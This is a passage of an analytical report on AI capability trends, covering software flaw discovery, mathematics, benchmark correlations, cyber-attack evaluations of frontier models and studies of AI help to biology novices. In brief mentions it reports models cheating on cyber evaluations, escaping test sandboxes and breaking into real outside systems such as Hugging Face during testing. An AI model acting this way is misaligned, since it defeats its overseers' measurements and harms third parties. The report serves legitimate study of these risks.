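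The clearest acceleration was in vulnerabilities, which are flaws an attacker could use. The table gives METR's counts for four sets of software, including cURL (which transfers data) and OpenSSL (which encrypts internet connections).

| Software | Flaws in all of 2025 | Flaws in 2026 so far | Share with an AI credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| cURL | 9 | 36 by 24 June | 42% |
| OpenSSL | 6 | 39 by 5 August | At least 46% |
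| Firefox | 210 | 342 by 4 August | 11% |
| Microsoft | 1,243 | 1,927 by 11 August | 1.3% |

By early August the main US database had recorded as many software flaws as in all of 2025. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) also reports a spike in disclosures after the arrival of Claude Mythos, an Anthropic model. Only a small share of the flaws in Firefox and Microsoft products were credited to AI, which leaves some doubt about what caused the increase there, although finders do not always mention the tools they used. Serious flaws generally increased less than minor ones, and the lists of flaws that attackers have exploited grew much more slowly.

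Mathematics also seemed to speed up, but important results are hard to count. New combinatorics papers on the main online archive rose from 377 in January to 743 in July. Because a paper is not necessarily a discovery, METR turned to existing lists of open problems. AI had helped to settle three of the listed problems in 2026, including the Jacobian conjecture, which was on the mathematician Stephen Smale's list for the twenty-first century. Solutions to Paul Erdős's many problems also seemed to be coming faster, but METR could date them only roughly and could not explain why the rate had already risen in 2024.

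METR examined seven series of improvements to algorithms and saw no clear acceleration in any of them. Stockfish, an open-source chess program, has gained an average of about 50 Elo rating points a year since 2013. Its developers credit a language model with one change, which made the program 0.6% faster. In the nanoGPT contest, where people compete to train a small language model as quickly as possible, AI had made five contributions, but they accounted for a fairly small share of the progress. An AI system cut the record time for training an image classifier by about 23%, to roughly two seconds, but this improvement was not unusually large by historical standards. Two of the other series had too few recent updates to be very informative. Nobody had improved the record in a long-running text compression contest since 2023, and a commercial optimisation program whose speed METR tracked has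 only one release a year.

This is a problem for any theory that explains uneven progress only by how easily results can be verified. A chess program's strength and a training run's duration are about as easy to check as anything in computing. METR also found the result puzzling, because researchers had reported in January that a simple, cheap AI method improved on the best known answers to all five optimisation problems they tried.

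METR suggested four possible explanations:

1. People may have spent more on using AI to find vulnerabilities. Anthropic alone offered up to $100 million worth of access to Mythos Preview for finding and fixing them.
2. Models may be better at some kinds of discovery, because of the nature of the problems or because developers trained them for it.
3. Companies may be keeping some discoveries secret.
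4. The records may be worse in some fields, which would hide an acceleration.

AI companies plausibly keep secret the algorithms they use themselves. In 2025 Google DeepMind announced that its AlphaEvolve system had found a way to cut Gemini's training time by 1%, and OpenAI later credited GPT-5.6 with helping to make text generation over 15% more efficient. The companies may have announced only a small part of what they have found. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) includes Anthropic's explanation that it made redactions to remove information that "could accelerate other AI developers". Anthropic also limits the help its public Fable 5 model gives with developing advanced language models, so outsiders may have a weaker research tool than the company's own staff.

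Secrecy is a much less convincing explanation for chess. Anyone can contribute to Stockfish, and AI companies have no obvious reason to hide a better chess program. It seems more likely that few people have paid for AI to work on chess programs, or that the remaining improvements are hard to find. Old software, by contrast, may contain many flaws that nobody had looked for carefully. If so, part of the surge in vulnerability reports could come from this backlog, and the rate could fall once the easier flaws have been found.

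The acceleration in mathematics became much harder to doubt in autumn 2026. METR counted six of the seven Millennium Prize problems as still open in August, and Patel noted that AI had solved one of them by November. That autumn's theoretical results on algorithms are weaker evidence of acceleration in optimisation, because six of METR's seven optimisation series track practical performance, and a proof that a computation needs fewer steps may not make any program faster.

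### The evidence for one general ability

Despite this unevenness, a model that does well on one benchmark usually does well on others. Luke Emberson and Yafah Edelman measured this pattern for Epoch AI in January 2026. They calculated a rank correlation for each pair of 15 benchmarks, which is 1 if both benchmarks put the models in the same order and 0 if the orders are unrelated. The median was 0.73. Correlations were almost as high between benchmarks in different categories, such as mathematics and coding (median 0.68), as between benchmarks in the same category (median 0.79).

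In an earlier analysis for Epoch AI, Burnham looked for the combinations of benchmark scores that best account for the differences between models. The first explained about half of the variation and gave similar positive weights to a wide range of benchmarks. The second was barely distinguishable from noise, but a colleague recognised it as a description of Anthropic's Claude models, which were good at working as agents and weaker at vision and advanced mathematics.

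Burnham calls the two possible explanations for such a strong common factor "deep" and "contingent". In a deep world, one underlying ability governs performance on tasks that look unrelated, so a developer who improves it gets better results everywhere. In a contingent world, the abilities are separate, but developers pay to improve each one because customers want them all. The scores would look about the same in both worlds, but domains that companies neglect would improve anyway in a deep world and could stay behind indefinitely in a contingent one.

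Burnham took the Claude pattern as slight evidence for the contingent world, since Anthropic had concentrated on coding and its models had not become exceptional at mathematics. A newer comparison points the same way. Lee reports in *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* that OpenAI's model set a record of 170 on Epoch's index for mathematics but scored 164 on the index for software engineering, behind Claude Fable 5.1's 167. These differences are small, and both models are very good at both subjects.

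Other researchers have not settled how many distinct abilities language models have. The *ADELE technical blog* contrasts a 2023 study that found three factors (reasoning, comprehension and language modelling) with another from that year that found only one. Psychologists have had a similar argument about human intelligence for more than a century. People who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others, but overlapping skills could produce that pattern even if no general ability exists.

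As Epoch AI points out, benchmarks that cover a long period are also more strongly correlated because models released years apart differ on almost any task. Similarly, height and vocabulary would be strongly correlated in a group of children aged 4 to 14, because the older children are ahead on both. The correlations between benchmarks might be much weaker among models released within the same few months.

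Even a perfect correlation would not rule out a long lag. It compares models with one another, not with people, so every model could be superhuman at coding and very poor at housework, and the models could still rank in the same order on both. It also doesn't measure how fast either ability is improving. Epoch's categories were mathematics, coding, reasoning and "other", which leaves the link between software and physical skill largely untested. The OECD does compare AI with people, on five-level scales, and rated leading chatbots at level 3 for language and GPT-4o at level 2 for social interaction. Those ratings are now old, and ratings from a single point in time can't show how fast abilities are improving.

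Epoch AI warns that a general index may also give a highly specialised model a low overall score, even if the model is very capable in its own domain. A model that was excellent at biology but poor at everything else could therefore look unremarkable.

### How a gap becomes a lag

Suppose, using hypothetical figures, that AI has a time horizon of 16 hours in the leading domain and 15 minutes in the trailing one. The first is 64 times as long as the second, so the two are six doublings apart.

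If two horizons both double every 4 months and one trails by 24 months, the lag stays at 24 months. If the trailing horizon doubles only every 12 months, the lag grows by eight months a year, because each doubling takes a year and took the leading horizon four months. The trailing horizon then needs six years to reach the leading horizon's present level, and by then the lag has grown from two years to six.

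A trailing domain can take years to catch up even if it improves faster. If its horizon doubles every 3 months and the leader's every 4, it reaches the leader's current horizon of 16 hours in a year and a half. But it gains only one doubling a year on the leader, so it takes six years to draw level.

The result is much more sensitive to the doubling time than to the starting levels. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) recalculated METR's results, allowing for more uncertainty in how long people take to complete the tasks. The doubling times changed by less than 10% in every version, but a systematic error in the human times could move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. An error of that size in one of the two horizons is about 1.2 doublings, which would change the lag by about five months if the trailing domain doubles every 4 months. Mistaking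 a 12-month doubling time for a 4-month one would make the forecast wrong by four years.

The calculation also assumes that every doubling is equally hard to achieve, although the advances needed to go from 15 to 30 minutes may be quite different from those needed to go from 8 to 16 hours. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (2026) reanalyses METR's data on 228 software tasks and examines how useful the measure is even for software. The measure may not work at all for robots, because a time horizon makes sense only where longer tasks are harder. Picking up a wet glass takes a person about a second, but it can be the hardest part of washing up for a robot.

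## Cyber capability: what has been measured

Cyber attack has most of the conditions that favour fast progress, and testers can measure it unusually directly by setting up a computer and letting a model try to break in. Scores have risen steeply, but the targets range from small puzzles to the latest version of a web browser, and success on the easier ones is weak evidence that a model could break into a well-defended organisation.

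### Puzzles, simulated networks and real software

The simplest tests are short puzzles called capture-the-flag challenges. The tester hides a piece of text, the flag, in a system with a weakness, and a model solves the puzzle by returning that text. Software can score the answers, so testers can compare many models over several years with little effort. But each puzzle tests only a few skills in isolation, and the format reveals that there is a weakness to find. The solution to a public puzzle may also be in the model's training data.

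A cyber range is a simulated computer network. The model starts with access to one part of the network and must take many steps to reach a goal, so the test covers planning and recovery from mistakes as well as individual skills. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests leading models, built two such ranges. As of spring 2026, neither had security staff watching for intruders, and there was no penalty for setting off alarms.

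The most realistic tests use real software. Some give the model a known flaw and require it to build an exploit, a working way to take advantage of the flaw. Others require it to find flaws itself, including zero-days, which the software's makers don't know about. A working exploit against a current product is unlikely to be a quirk of the test. A failed search is harder to interpret, because nobody knows how many flaws there were. Even a success leaves untested much of what a real attacker has to do, such as staying unnoticed inside an organisation for weeks.

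Any of these scores can be too high if the model cheats. AISI reported in July 2026 that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations.

### AISI's estimates of the doubling time

AISI has tested leading models since November 2023. According to its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report*, the best models completed apprentice-level cyber tasks about half the time, up from just over 10% in early 2024. In 2025 AISI also tested the first model that could complete expert-level tasks, which typically require more than ten years of experience. The time horizon, which is the length of cyber tasks models can complete, measured by how long they take a human expert, rose from under ten minutes in early 2023 to over an hour by mid-2025. AISI estimated that it was doubling every eight months or less, roughly.

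An amateur estimate from mid-2025, based on five sets of tasks, gave a similar doubling time of about five months but a time horizon of only six minutes. The two horizons differ tenfold because the tasks, the human completion times and the limits on the models all differed. As with METR's comparison across domains, the rate of progress is easier to estimate than the level of capability.

AISI's next estimate, in *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* (May 2026), was much faster, with a doubling time of 4.7 months for the period since late 2024. At that rate, a horizon grows about 34-fold in two years, compared with eightfold if it doubles every eight months. Some of the difference may arise because the newer estimate starts with the first reasoning models and leaves out the slower years before them. The doubling time stayed between 4.1 and 5 months when AISI dropped each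 model in turn, so the estimate does not depend heavily on any one model.

Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 then beat even the faster trend. AISI could not tell whether these results were a one-off jump or the start of a new trend, partly because its tasks had become too easy. Only six tasks would take an expert eight hours or more, with the longest taking 12 hours. Mythos Preview solved all six on every attempt. AISI had also timed human experts on only a little over a third of its tasks and relied on experts' guesses for the rest.

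The measured horizon also depends on how much computation the tester allows. Testers count this in tokens, the words or parts of words that a model reads and writes. AISI allowed 2.5 million tokens per task to compare old and new models fairly. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that raising the limit to 50 million tokens lifted the best models' horizon at an 80% success rate from roughly 2 hours to 14 hours. The trend over the past year also became about 60% steeper, because newer models make better use of a high limit. For example, a doubling time of four months under the lower limit would shorten to two and a half months under the higher one.

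The appropriate horizon for cyber therefore depends on how much an attacker can spend per target. The lower figure is a better guide to what someone could do cheaply against many targets, and the higher figure to what a well-funded attacker could do against one. Progress was also less smooth than the averages suggest, since newer models did worse than their predecessors on roughly 10 to 30% of tasks, depending on the test set.

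### The 32-step network

AISI's main range, The Last Ones, simulates a 32-step attack on a corporate network, from exploring the network to taking it over completely. AISI estimates that a human expert would need about 20 hours to complete it. *Measuring AI Agents’ Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* compares seven models released between August 2024 and February 2026 on this range and on Cooling Tower, which simulates a seven-step attack on an industrial control system. Each time the researchers multiplied the computing budget by the same factor, performance rose by about the same amount, with no sign of levelling off.

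Mythos Preview was the first model to finish the 32-step attack. In April 2026 it succeeded in 3 of 10 attempts and averaged 22 steps, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Mythos Preview also solved 73% of AISI's expert-level puzzles. No model could solve any of them before April 2025. Mythos Preview failed to complete Cooling Tower, but it got stuck in the part of the network made up of ordinary office computers, so the result is weak evidence about its ability to attack industrial equipment.

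By May, a newer version of Mythos Preview had finished the 32-step attack in 6 of 10 attempts and Cooling Tower in 3 of 10. GPT-5.5 had finished the 32-step attack in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, the difference between the two models on the 32-step attack could easily be luck. The evidence is much stronger that both companies' models outperform earlier models, none of which had completed an attack.

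AISI concluded that Mythos Preview could attack at least small, weakly defended networks on its own once someone had given it access. AISI could not say whether the model would succeed against a well-defended network. The first finding is already a serious concern for companies that run out-of-date software and have nobody monitoring their networks.

### Finding flaws and exploiting them

Anthropic announced Mythos Preview on 7 April 2026. Citing the model's hacking ability, the company gave access only to selected organisations, under a programme called Project Glasswing, so that they could secure their software. Sceptics suspected Anthropic of exaggerating. The dispute was hard to settle at first because, as Anthropic acknowledged, no public test of exploit-building was difficult enough to measure the model properly.

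Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) gathered the public evidence in June and treated finding flaws and exploiting them as separate skills. An attacker needs both, and being able to find a flaw does not mean being able to exploit it.

Epoch combined about 15 benchmarks into one index of how well models exploit flaws. Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a 90% confidence interval of 3 to 13 months. GPT-5.5 was about three months ahead. Epoch found two reasons why many people had thought the two models were equal. Some testers had used an early version of Mythos Preview, weaker than the one Anthropic gave its partners, and several of the older benchmarks were so easy that both models scored close to the maximum.

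The evidence on finding flaws was less clear. The number of serious flaws recorded among 21 notable organisations was 142% above the 2025 baseline in April and 262% above it in May. But Glasswing paid for a lot of searching, and earlier models might have found many of the same flaws with the same budget. AISLE, a security start-up, reported that even some small open models could recognise several of the flaws Anthropic used to demonstrate Mythos Preview, although recognising a flaw may be easier than finding it in a large program.

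The companies that used Mythos Preview were mostly impressed. Mozilla, which makes Firefox, thought it was as good as elite security researchers, though the model found no entirely new types of flaw. Palo Alto Networks said that leading models, including OpenAI's, did the equivalent of a year's security testing in under three weeks. In cURL, however, Mythos Preview found one minor flaw and raised four false alarms, and the lead maintainer saw no evidence that it was better than earlier AI tools. METR's count of flaws in cURL rose sharply in 2026, with many credited to AI, which fits the view that AI in general had found many flaws there but Mythos Preview added little.

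Epoch concluded that the practical advantage in finding flaws probably came from fewer false alarms and better judgment of which flaws were serious. That could still save maintainers a lot of work. If each report takes an hour to check, raising the share of real reports from one in five to four in five cuts the time spent per real flaw from five hours to an hour and a quarter.

Results from a later Anthropic model also suggest that a model's skill at finding flaws can differ from its skill at exploiting them. Anthropic did not train Claude Opus 5 specifically for cyber, yet the model was better at finding flaws than its predecessor. It remained far behind Mythos 5, the successor to Mythos Preview, at exploiting them.

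### Models released in autumn 2026

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 and rated it "Critical" for cyber, the first of its models to get that rating. Under the company's safety framework, a model is Critical if, without human help, it can either find and exploit zero-days of every severity in many hardened (heavily protected) systems, or plan and carry out a new kind of attack on hardened targets given only a broad goal. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI delayed parts of the model's development and release to strengthen safeguards, and limited access to the model's most advanced cyber abilities.

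The evidence for the rating varies in quality. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) reports a perfect score on ExploitBench, a set of 41 known flaws in a browser component, but warns that Astra may have seen information about old flaws during training. In one case, it failed to exploit the flaw it had been given and succeeded by remembering another. OpenAI therefore built a second test from flaws that became public after Astra's training data ended. Astra again did much better than its predecessor, GPT-5.6 Sol, and used two zero-days during the test.

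OpenAI's most striking results came from long attempts to attack real products. Staff gave Astra a goal, the source code, standard tools and up to 64 sub-agents, but offered no ideas. Astra built a working attack on a browser in 29 hours. Experts then noticed that the browser version it had attacked lacked some of the protections in the public release, and Astra needed another 12 hours to adapt its attack to that release. It also gained full control of a hardened operating system within 12 hours, starting from an ordinary user's account.

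Irregular, a security company that tests AI models, independently evaluated GPT-6 Astra on its FrontierCyber test, which uses current, off-the-shelf software and hardware with no planted flaws. *Assessing GPT-6 Astra* reports that the model solved 86 of 226 challenges, compared with 34 for GPT-5.6 Sol.

| Irregular's test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierCyber, easy | 14% | 63% |
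| FrontierCyber, medium | 15% | 30% |
| FrontierCyber, hard | 17% | 39% |
| FrontierCyber, elite | 0% | 0% |
| Multi-stage attack scenarios | 27% | 59% |
| Evasion puzzles | 51% | 52% |

The difficulty labels are not very good predictions, since both models did better on hard challenges than on medium ones. Evasion barely improved, although avoiding detection is one of the main things a model would need to do on a network with active defenders. The evasion result comes from only some of the 22 puzzles, so it is weak evidence at most.

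Irregular saw no successful attacks on fully hardened targets, which is in tension with OpenAI's rating. The two companies may define "hardened" differently, and OpenAI's own experts gave the model a great deal of time and computation. But the detailed public evidence of success against hardened products comes mainly from one browser and one operating system, while the threshold refers to "many" systems. OpenAI's rating is a reasonable precaution, and partly a judgment about what Astra could do beyond the cases OpenAI has described.

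Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 matched or exceeded Mythos 5 across its cyber tests. In November the company reported that Mythos 5.2 was better still at finding flaws and less likely to break out of its test environment (Kovacs, 2026, *Anthropic Rolls Out Mythos 5.2 With Improved Bug Hunting, Fewer Sandbox Escapes*).

### From capability to harm

Models have already broken into real organisations by accident. In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that models under test had reached the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, according to Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four cases in which its own models got into outside systems during tests, and AISI's *Incident Report* discloses that agents AISI was testing acted against real people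 and organisations. These incidents show that models can break into real systems as well as simulated ones, but not how often criminals succeed with AI.

Counts of flaws are a more systematic source, but it matters which flaws they include. The US government and the security company VulnCheck publish lists of flaws that attackers are known to have exploited. METR found that such lists grew much more slowly than reports of new flaws, so most of the surge in reports consisted of flaws that nobody was known to have exploited. Lists of exploited flaws are still an imperfect measure of harm, because attackers can use one flaw against a single company or against thousands.

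After a flaw is recorded, someone still has to confirm the report, write a fix and publish it, and then every user has to install it. AI can help with the first steps, and OpenAI had Astra draft reports and fixes for the flaws it found. But many organisations are slow to install updates, and AI can't make them do it. A hospital, for example, may not be willing to restart its computers during the day. Both OpenAI and Irregular withheld technical details because some systems might still be vulnerable.

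This delay makes the jump in exploiting flaws more worrying than the surge in finding them. Several benchmarks in Epoch's index start from a known flaw, which puts the model in the position of an attacker who reads about a flaw before the target has installed the fix. Epoch expects that if such models became widely available, organisations would have to install fixes much faster to prevent a big increase in successful attacks.

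### Why harm has not risen as fast as ability

One explanation is that attackers don't yet have the best models. Anthropic expected other companies to take 6 to 18 months to match Mythos Preview. GPT-5.5 came close within a month, according to Axios' *OpenAI isn’t far behind Mythos’ hacking powers* (2026), although Epoch's index later showed a larger gap. Companies can put safeguards on models they run themselves, but anyone can download and modify an open-weight model. AISI found in July that leading open-weight models performed like closed models released 4 to 7 months earlier, down from 6 to 10 months for most of 2025. If the 4-to-7-month gap applied to Mythos Preview, open-weight models would match it between August and November 2026. AISI warned against assuming this, because its comparison did not show whether open models would reproduce the latest jumps in capability.

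Another possibility is that defenders gain as much as attackers. Software companies have their own source code, can search it with many agents at once, and got access to Mythos Preview first. If they are using up a limited stock of old flaws, the surge in reports means attackers will find less to exploit later. Mythos Preview found little in cURL's heavily checked code, which fits this possibility, but cURL has unusually careful maintainers. The benchmarks can't settle this, because only one of those in Epoch's index focuses explicitly on defence.

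The 2026 counts may also be flat because the harm is still to come or is already happening unnoticed. A flaw appears on a list of exploited flaws only after someone detects an attack and traces its cause, and careful intruders try to prevent both. Criminals also need time to change how they work.

These explanations are compatible, but restricted access seems the best supported for the spring and summer of 2026, because attackers had difficulty getting the strongest models. It is also the least reassuring explanation in the long run. Once open-weight models catch up with Mythos Preview, the number of exploited flaws should rise within months if limited access was the main protection, but stay low if defenders are keeping up.

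### Whether cyber is ahead in level, rate or arrival

AI is clearly at a higher level in cyber than in robotics, even if tests greatly overstate its cyber ability. Naam compared benchmarks with work inside OpenAI and found a 33-fold gap. If cyber tests exaggerated by as much, AISI's 14-hour horizon would shrink to tasks that take an expert about 25 minutes. AI that could do such tasks would still be useful to an attacker, who can run many attempts.

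There is much less evidence that cyber improves at an unusual rate. AISI calculated from METR's data that the horizon for general software tasks had doubled every 4.2 months since late 2024, slightly faster than the 4.7 months it estimated for cyber. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* reports that AISI considers cyber ability increasingly a by-product of general improvements in programming and autonomy. If AI keeps getting better at software, it should therefore get better at hacking too, even if no company aims for that.

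When AI reaches a harmful level of cyber capability depends on the target. It reached a dangerous level against small, weakly defended networks by April 2026, at least for someone who already had access to one. OpenAI's tests suggest that it had begun to reach that level against hardened products by September. In the same system card, OpenAI rated Astra one level lower in biology than in cyber, at High, and below High in AI self-improvement. OpenAI defines its thresholds separately for each domain, so the ratings do not share a common scale, but cyber was the first domain in which it judged that a model had reached the top level. Nobody has yet published a test showing that a model can take over a large, actively defended network unaided. AISI is now building test ranges that include defenders.

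## Biology: knowledge, design and laboratory work

Unlike cyber attack, biology is only partly digital. It has three layers that may advance at different speeds. Knowledge (answering questions and working out why an experiment failed) and design (proposing new molecules or genetic sequences on a computer) are digital. Laboratory work, which means carrying out the experiment, is physical whether a person or a machine does it. Most published scores measure knowledge, although most of the worry is about what people could do in a laboratory.

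### Expert-level answers

AISI gave models more than 280 open-ended biology questions on tasks such as planning experiments and interpreting the output of scientific software. People with PhDs or similar experience scored 38%. Models first passed them in early 2024, and by late 2025 the best scored up to about 61%, which is 60% higher in relative terms. On troubleshooting questions, experts scored 44% and the best models roughly 83%, almost 90% higher. Models did not overtake the experts on questions that included photographs of equipment or samples until mid-2025.

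AISI also asked models to write full instructions for experiments. An AI grader scored the instructions, and AISI then tried some of them in a laboratory to check that high scores meant they would work. Models first wrote workable instructions in late 2024. Non-experts' odds of writing a feasible plan for a virology experiment were 4.7 times higher with AI than with the internet alone (confidence interval 2.8 to 7.9). These results are better evidence of practical value than quiz scores, though the non-experts only had to write a plan, not follow it.

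The Virology Capabilities Test, from the biosecurity organisation SecureBio, has 322 questions about practical problems in virology laboratories and leaves out overtly hazardous material. Each question offers several statements, and the model has to pick out all the true ones. Random guessing on a question with five statements would succeed about once in 32 tries. Virologists, who could look things up but not consult AI or colleagues, averaged about 22%.

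Models passed that level some time ago. In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of virologists on questions from their own specialties, according to a METR essay (2026) on testing AI in biology. In April 2026, GPT-5.5 scored 52%, higher than every expert who had taken the test. SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026) gives OpenAI's November model a score of about 61%, and a similar score on a newer version of the test that is harder to pass by taking shortcuts. These figures exclude questions a model refused to answer, and SecureBio had access to versions with some safeguards switched off. The scores therefore show what the models know, not how much help a member of the public would get.

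Progress within this layer has been uneven. GPT-6.2 Astra scored about three percentage points higher than GPT-6 Astra on the virology test, but lower on tests of molecular biology and very specialised knowledge. SecureBio saw no distinct step change. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many benchmark tasks are no longer informative. Recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks, which in theory are the most relevant to real risks, so a benchmark's average score can hide progress on the tasks that matter most.

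Developers also report results on different parts of the same test. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), for example, covers only the virology questions that need no images, which excludes 172 questions, and warns against treating the result as a score on the full benchmark. Much of what goes wrong in a laboratory has to be seen, so a text-only score leaves out a lot of the job.

In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) tested whether AI helps people with no training do difficult biology tasks on a computer. The 57 novices had up to 13 hours for the longest tasks. Their accuracy was about 5% with the internet alone and about 17% with AI. The researchers describe this as 4.16 times more accurate, but that figure is an odds ratio (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87), and accuracy itself rose a little over threefold. On the virology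 test, novices scored 27.7% with AI and 5.1% without it, while experts scored 22.2%.

The models often did better alone than when a novice was using them. AI made no clear difference on one set of tasks where the novices had already been given the key scientific paper. Zhang and colleagues suspect that finding the right source was much of the difficulty in those tasks, so AI could help less once the novices had it.

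### Designs and their confirmation

AI design work in biology relies mainly on specialised models. The UK AI Security Institute's *Can AI coding agents rebuild biological AI tools from a paper?* (2026) describes tools that predict the structures of proteins or design new molecules, many of which their developers have released openly. The 2024 Nobel Prize in Chemistry went to David Baker for designing proteins by computer, and to Demis Hassabis and John Jumper for predicting protein structures with AI. Researchers had confirmed the predictions by comparing them with structures measured in laboratories, and Baker's group had confirmed its designs by making proteins that do not exist in nature.

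Predictions are much easier to check than designs. If a laboratory has already measured the structure a model predicts, software can score the prediction at once. A new molecule has no existing measurements to compare against, so someone has to make it and test it. A design model can produce thousands of candidates in an afternoon, but the computer's estimates of their quality may all be wrong in the same way.

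General-purpose models can also do some of this work. In AISI's tests up to October 2025, they handled separate parts of a sequence-design task but struggled to complete it from start to finish. More recent tests require judgment as well as technique. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes one in which OpenAI's model must predict the results of 21 experiments that seven academics have not yet shared publicly, so it cannot have read the answers. In another, the model must invent new methods in computational biology and is graded separately on originality and accuracy. OpenAI treats both tests as exploratory. It also invited two leading experts in pandemic science to test whether the model could come up with new biological threats, and they judged it weak at this. Their finding is reassuring, but it covers only one kind of creativity in one model and rests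 on two people's judgment.

Even a successful design can take years to have much effect. Insilico Medicine used AI to find rentosertib, a drug for lung scarring. On 9 September 2026 it gave the drug to the first patient in a Phase 3 trial, the large trial that normally comes before approval, according to *Insilico Medicine Doses First Patient in GENESIS-IPF-3* (2026). The company calls it the first such trial of a drug from generative AI. The lead investigator expects approval to take another three to four years if things go well, which means 2029 or 2030. If the time horizon for software tasks kept doubling every four months, it would double 9 to 12 times in those three to four years.

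Much of that delay exists because a medicine has to be safe. Someone who wanted to cause harm would not run a Phase 3 trial, so rentosertib's timeline helps estimate how slowly AI may improve medicine but is a poor guide to how long misuse would take. Both still require someone to make a physical product and find out whether it works.

### Novices in real laboratories

The largest published trial of AI help in a laboratory took place in Cambridge, Massachusetts, between June and August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) describes the trial, which recruited 153 people with almost no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates. The researchers randomly assigned 77 to use AI and the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. Over eight weeks, the participants had 39 four-hour sessions to work through five tasks that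 together modelled a demanding piece of virology. Nobody taught them how to do the tasks. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which group each sample came from.

Only four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) completed all three core tasks. The ratio of the AI group's rate to the internet group's has a 95% confidence interval of 0.24 to 2.62, so this result alone is compatible with AI making success much less likely or more than twice as likely.

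AI did seem to help with parts of the work. On the easiest core task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that narrowly missed statistical significance. Among people who attended nearly every session, the gap was wider (79.7% against 62.5%) and significant. The AI group also completed this task about six days sooner. The researchers divided four of the tasks into 22 steps, and the AI group had a higher completion rate on 21 of them.

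Hong and colleagues then pooled the results from all five tasks, an analysis they chose after seeing how few people had finished. They estimated that AI made a novice about 1.4 times as likely to succeed at a typical task of this kind, with a 95% credible interval of 0.74 to 2.62. That range makes a fivefold or tenfold improvement from those models very unlikely, but it is also consistent with no benefit.

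The trial turned out to be too small because fewer participants finished than expected. Its designers had assumed that about 40% of the AI group and 19% of the internet group would finish, and specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted 27% and 12%. As a result, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a true doubling of the odds of finishing. METR, which employs one of the trial's authors, reports that several people nevertheless lowered their estimates of current risk. That seems reasonable, because the forecasters had underestimated how hard the work was, with or without AI.

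*Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) reports an earlier pilot at Los Alamos National Laboratory in the United States. It had only ten participants, all employees who had never worked in a biology laboratory. The researchers gave half of them OpenAI's o1 model and asked everyone to complete a common three-day procedure. Three of the five people with AI succeeded at the first attempt, compared with one of the five without it. If AI made no difference, a split at least this favourable to it would happen by chance about a quarter of the time.

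After a second attempt, four people in the AI group had succeeded. The total for the other group is unclear, because the paper reports one more success but gives the new total as three. Staff also helped anyone who got stuck. The researchers' observations from the pilot are more useful than its success rates.

| Study | People | AI models | Measure of success | With AI | Without AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
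| Zhang and colleagues | 57 | Mostly from the first half of 2025 | Accuracy on computer-based tasks | About 17% | About 5% |
| Romero-Severson and colleagues | 10 | o1 | Laboratory procedure, first attempt | 3 of 5 | 1 of 5 |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Leading models of mid-2025 | Easiest core laboratory task | 68.8% | 55.3% |
| Hong and colleagues | 153 | Leading models of mid-2025 | All three core laboratory tasks | 5.2% | 6.6% |

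The study of computer-based tasks and the large laboratory trial used many of the same models, including o3, Gemini 2.5 Pro and Claude Opus 4, so the age of the models cannot explain why AI helped so much more with computer-based tasks than with laboratory work.

AISI is more positive about AI's help in the laboratory. It reports that novices in its internal studies could succeed at hard laboratory tasks with AI, and that those who used the model more were more likely to succeed. It has not published the sample sizes or success rates with that statement. In the Massachusetts trial, heavier use of AI did not predict success even on the easiest core task. People who are doing well may also have more to ask about, so a link between use and success would not show that AI caused the success.

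### Why the layers disagree

The usual explanation is tacit knowledge, which people pick up by practice and find hard to put into words. The trial offers some support for this. Participants in both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource, ahead of any single AI model, which suggests that they needed to watch someone do the work. Between weeks two and eight, participants with AI came to think it was less helpful, while those without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

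But tacit knowledge is only part of the explanation. In *Why didn't LLMs uplift novices in the lab?*, Rodriguez, Mak and Admans (2026) reviewed participants' notebooks and conversations with AI for one of the core tasks. Participants had to make some decisions on a computer before starting the lab work. The original analysis counted 56 people in the AI group as having passed this stage, and 12 of them (21%) completed the task, which made the hands-on work look like the main obstacle.

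The notebooks showed that only 29 people had used a plan that could have worked. Among them, the success rate for the hands-on part could be as high as 41%. The models had often given wrong advice on a purely digital problem, where one would expect them to be most useful. Some failures that had looked like poor lab skill were therefore due to bad information. Hands-on skill still mattered, since 17 of the 29 people with a workable plan did not finish.

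This also helps explain why test scores were misleading. Experts write benchmark questions with the right technical terms and the relevant details. A novice may leave out an important detail and may not notice when the answer is wrong, so two people can get very different value from the same model. Hong and colleagues found that 40% of the AI group never uploaded an image, although the models could interpret photographs.

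The problem remains when an AI system controls the equipment directly. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (2026) reviews a 2025 study in which AI agents planned experiments with a specialised microscope, operated it and analysed the results. Models that answered questions about the subject well were not reliably competent at the work. Human inexperience cannot explain this, because the agents operated the microscope themselves.

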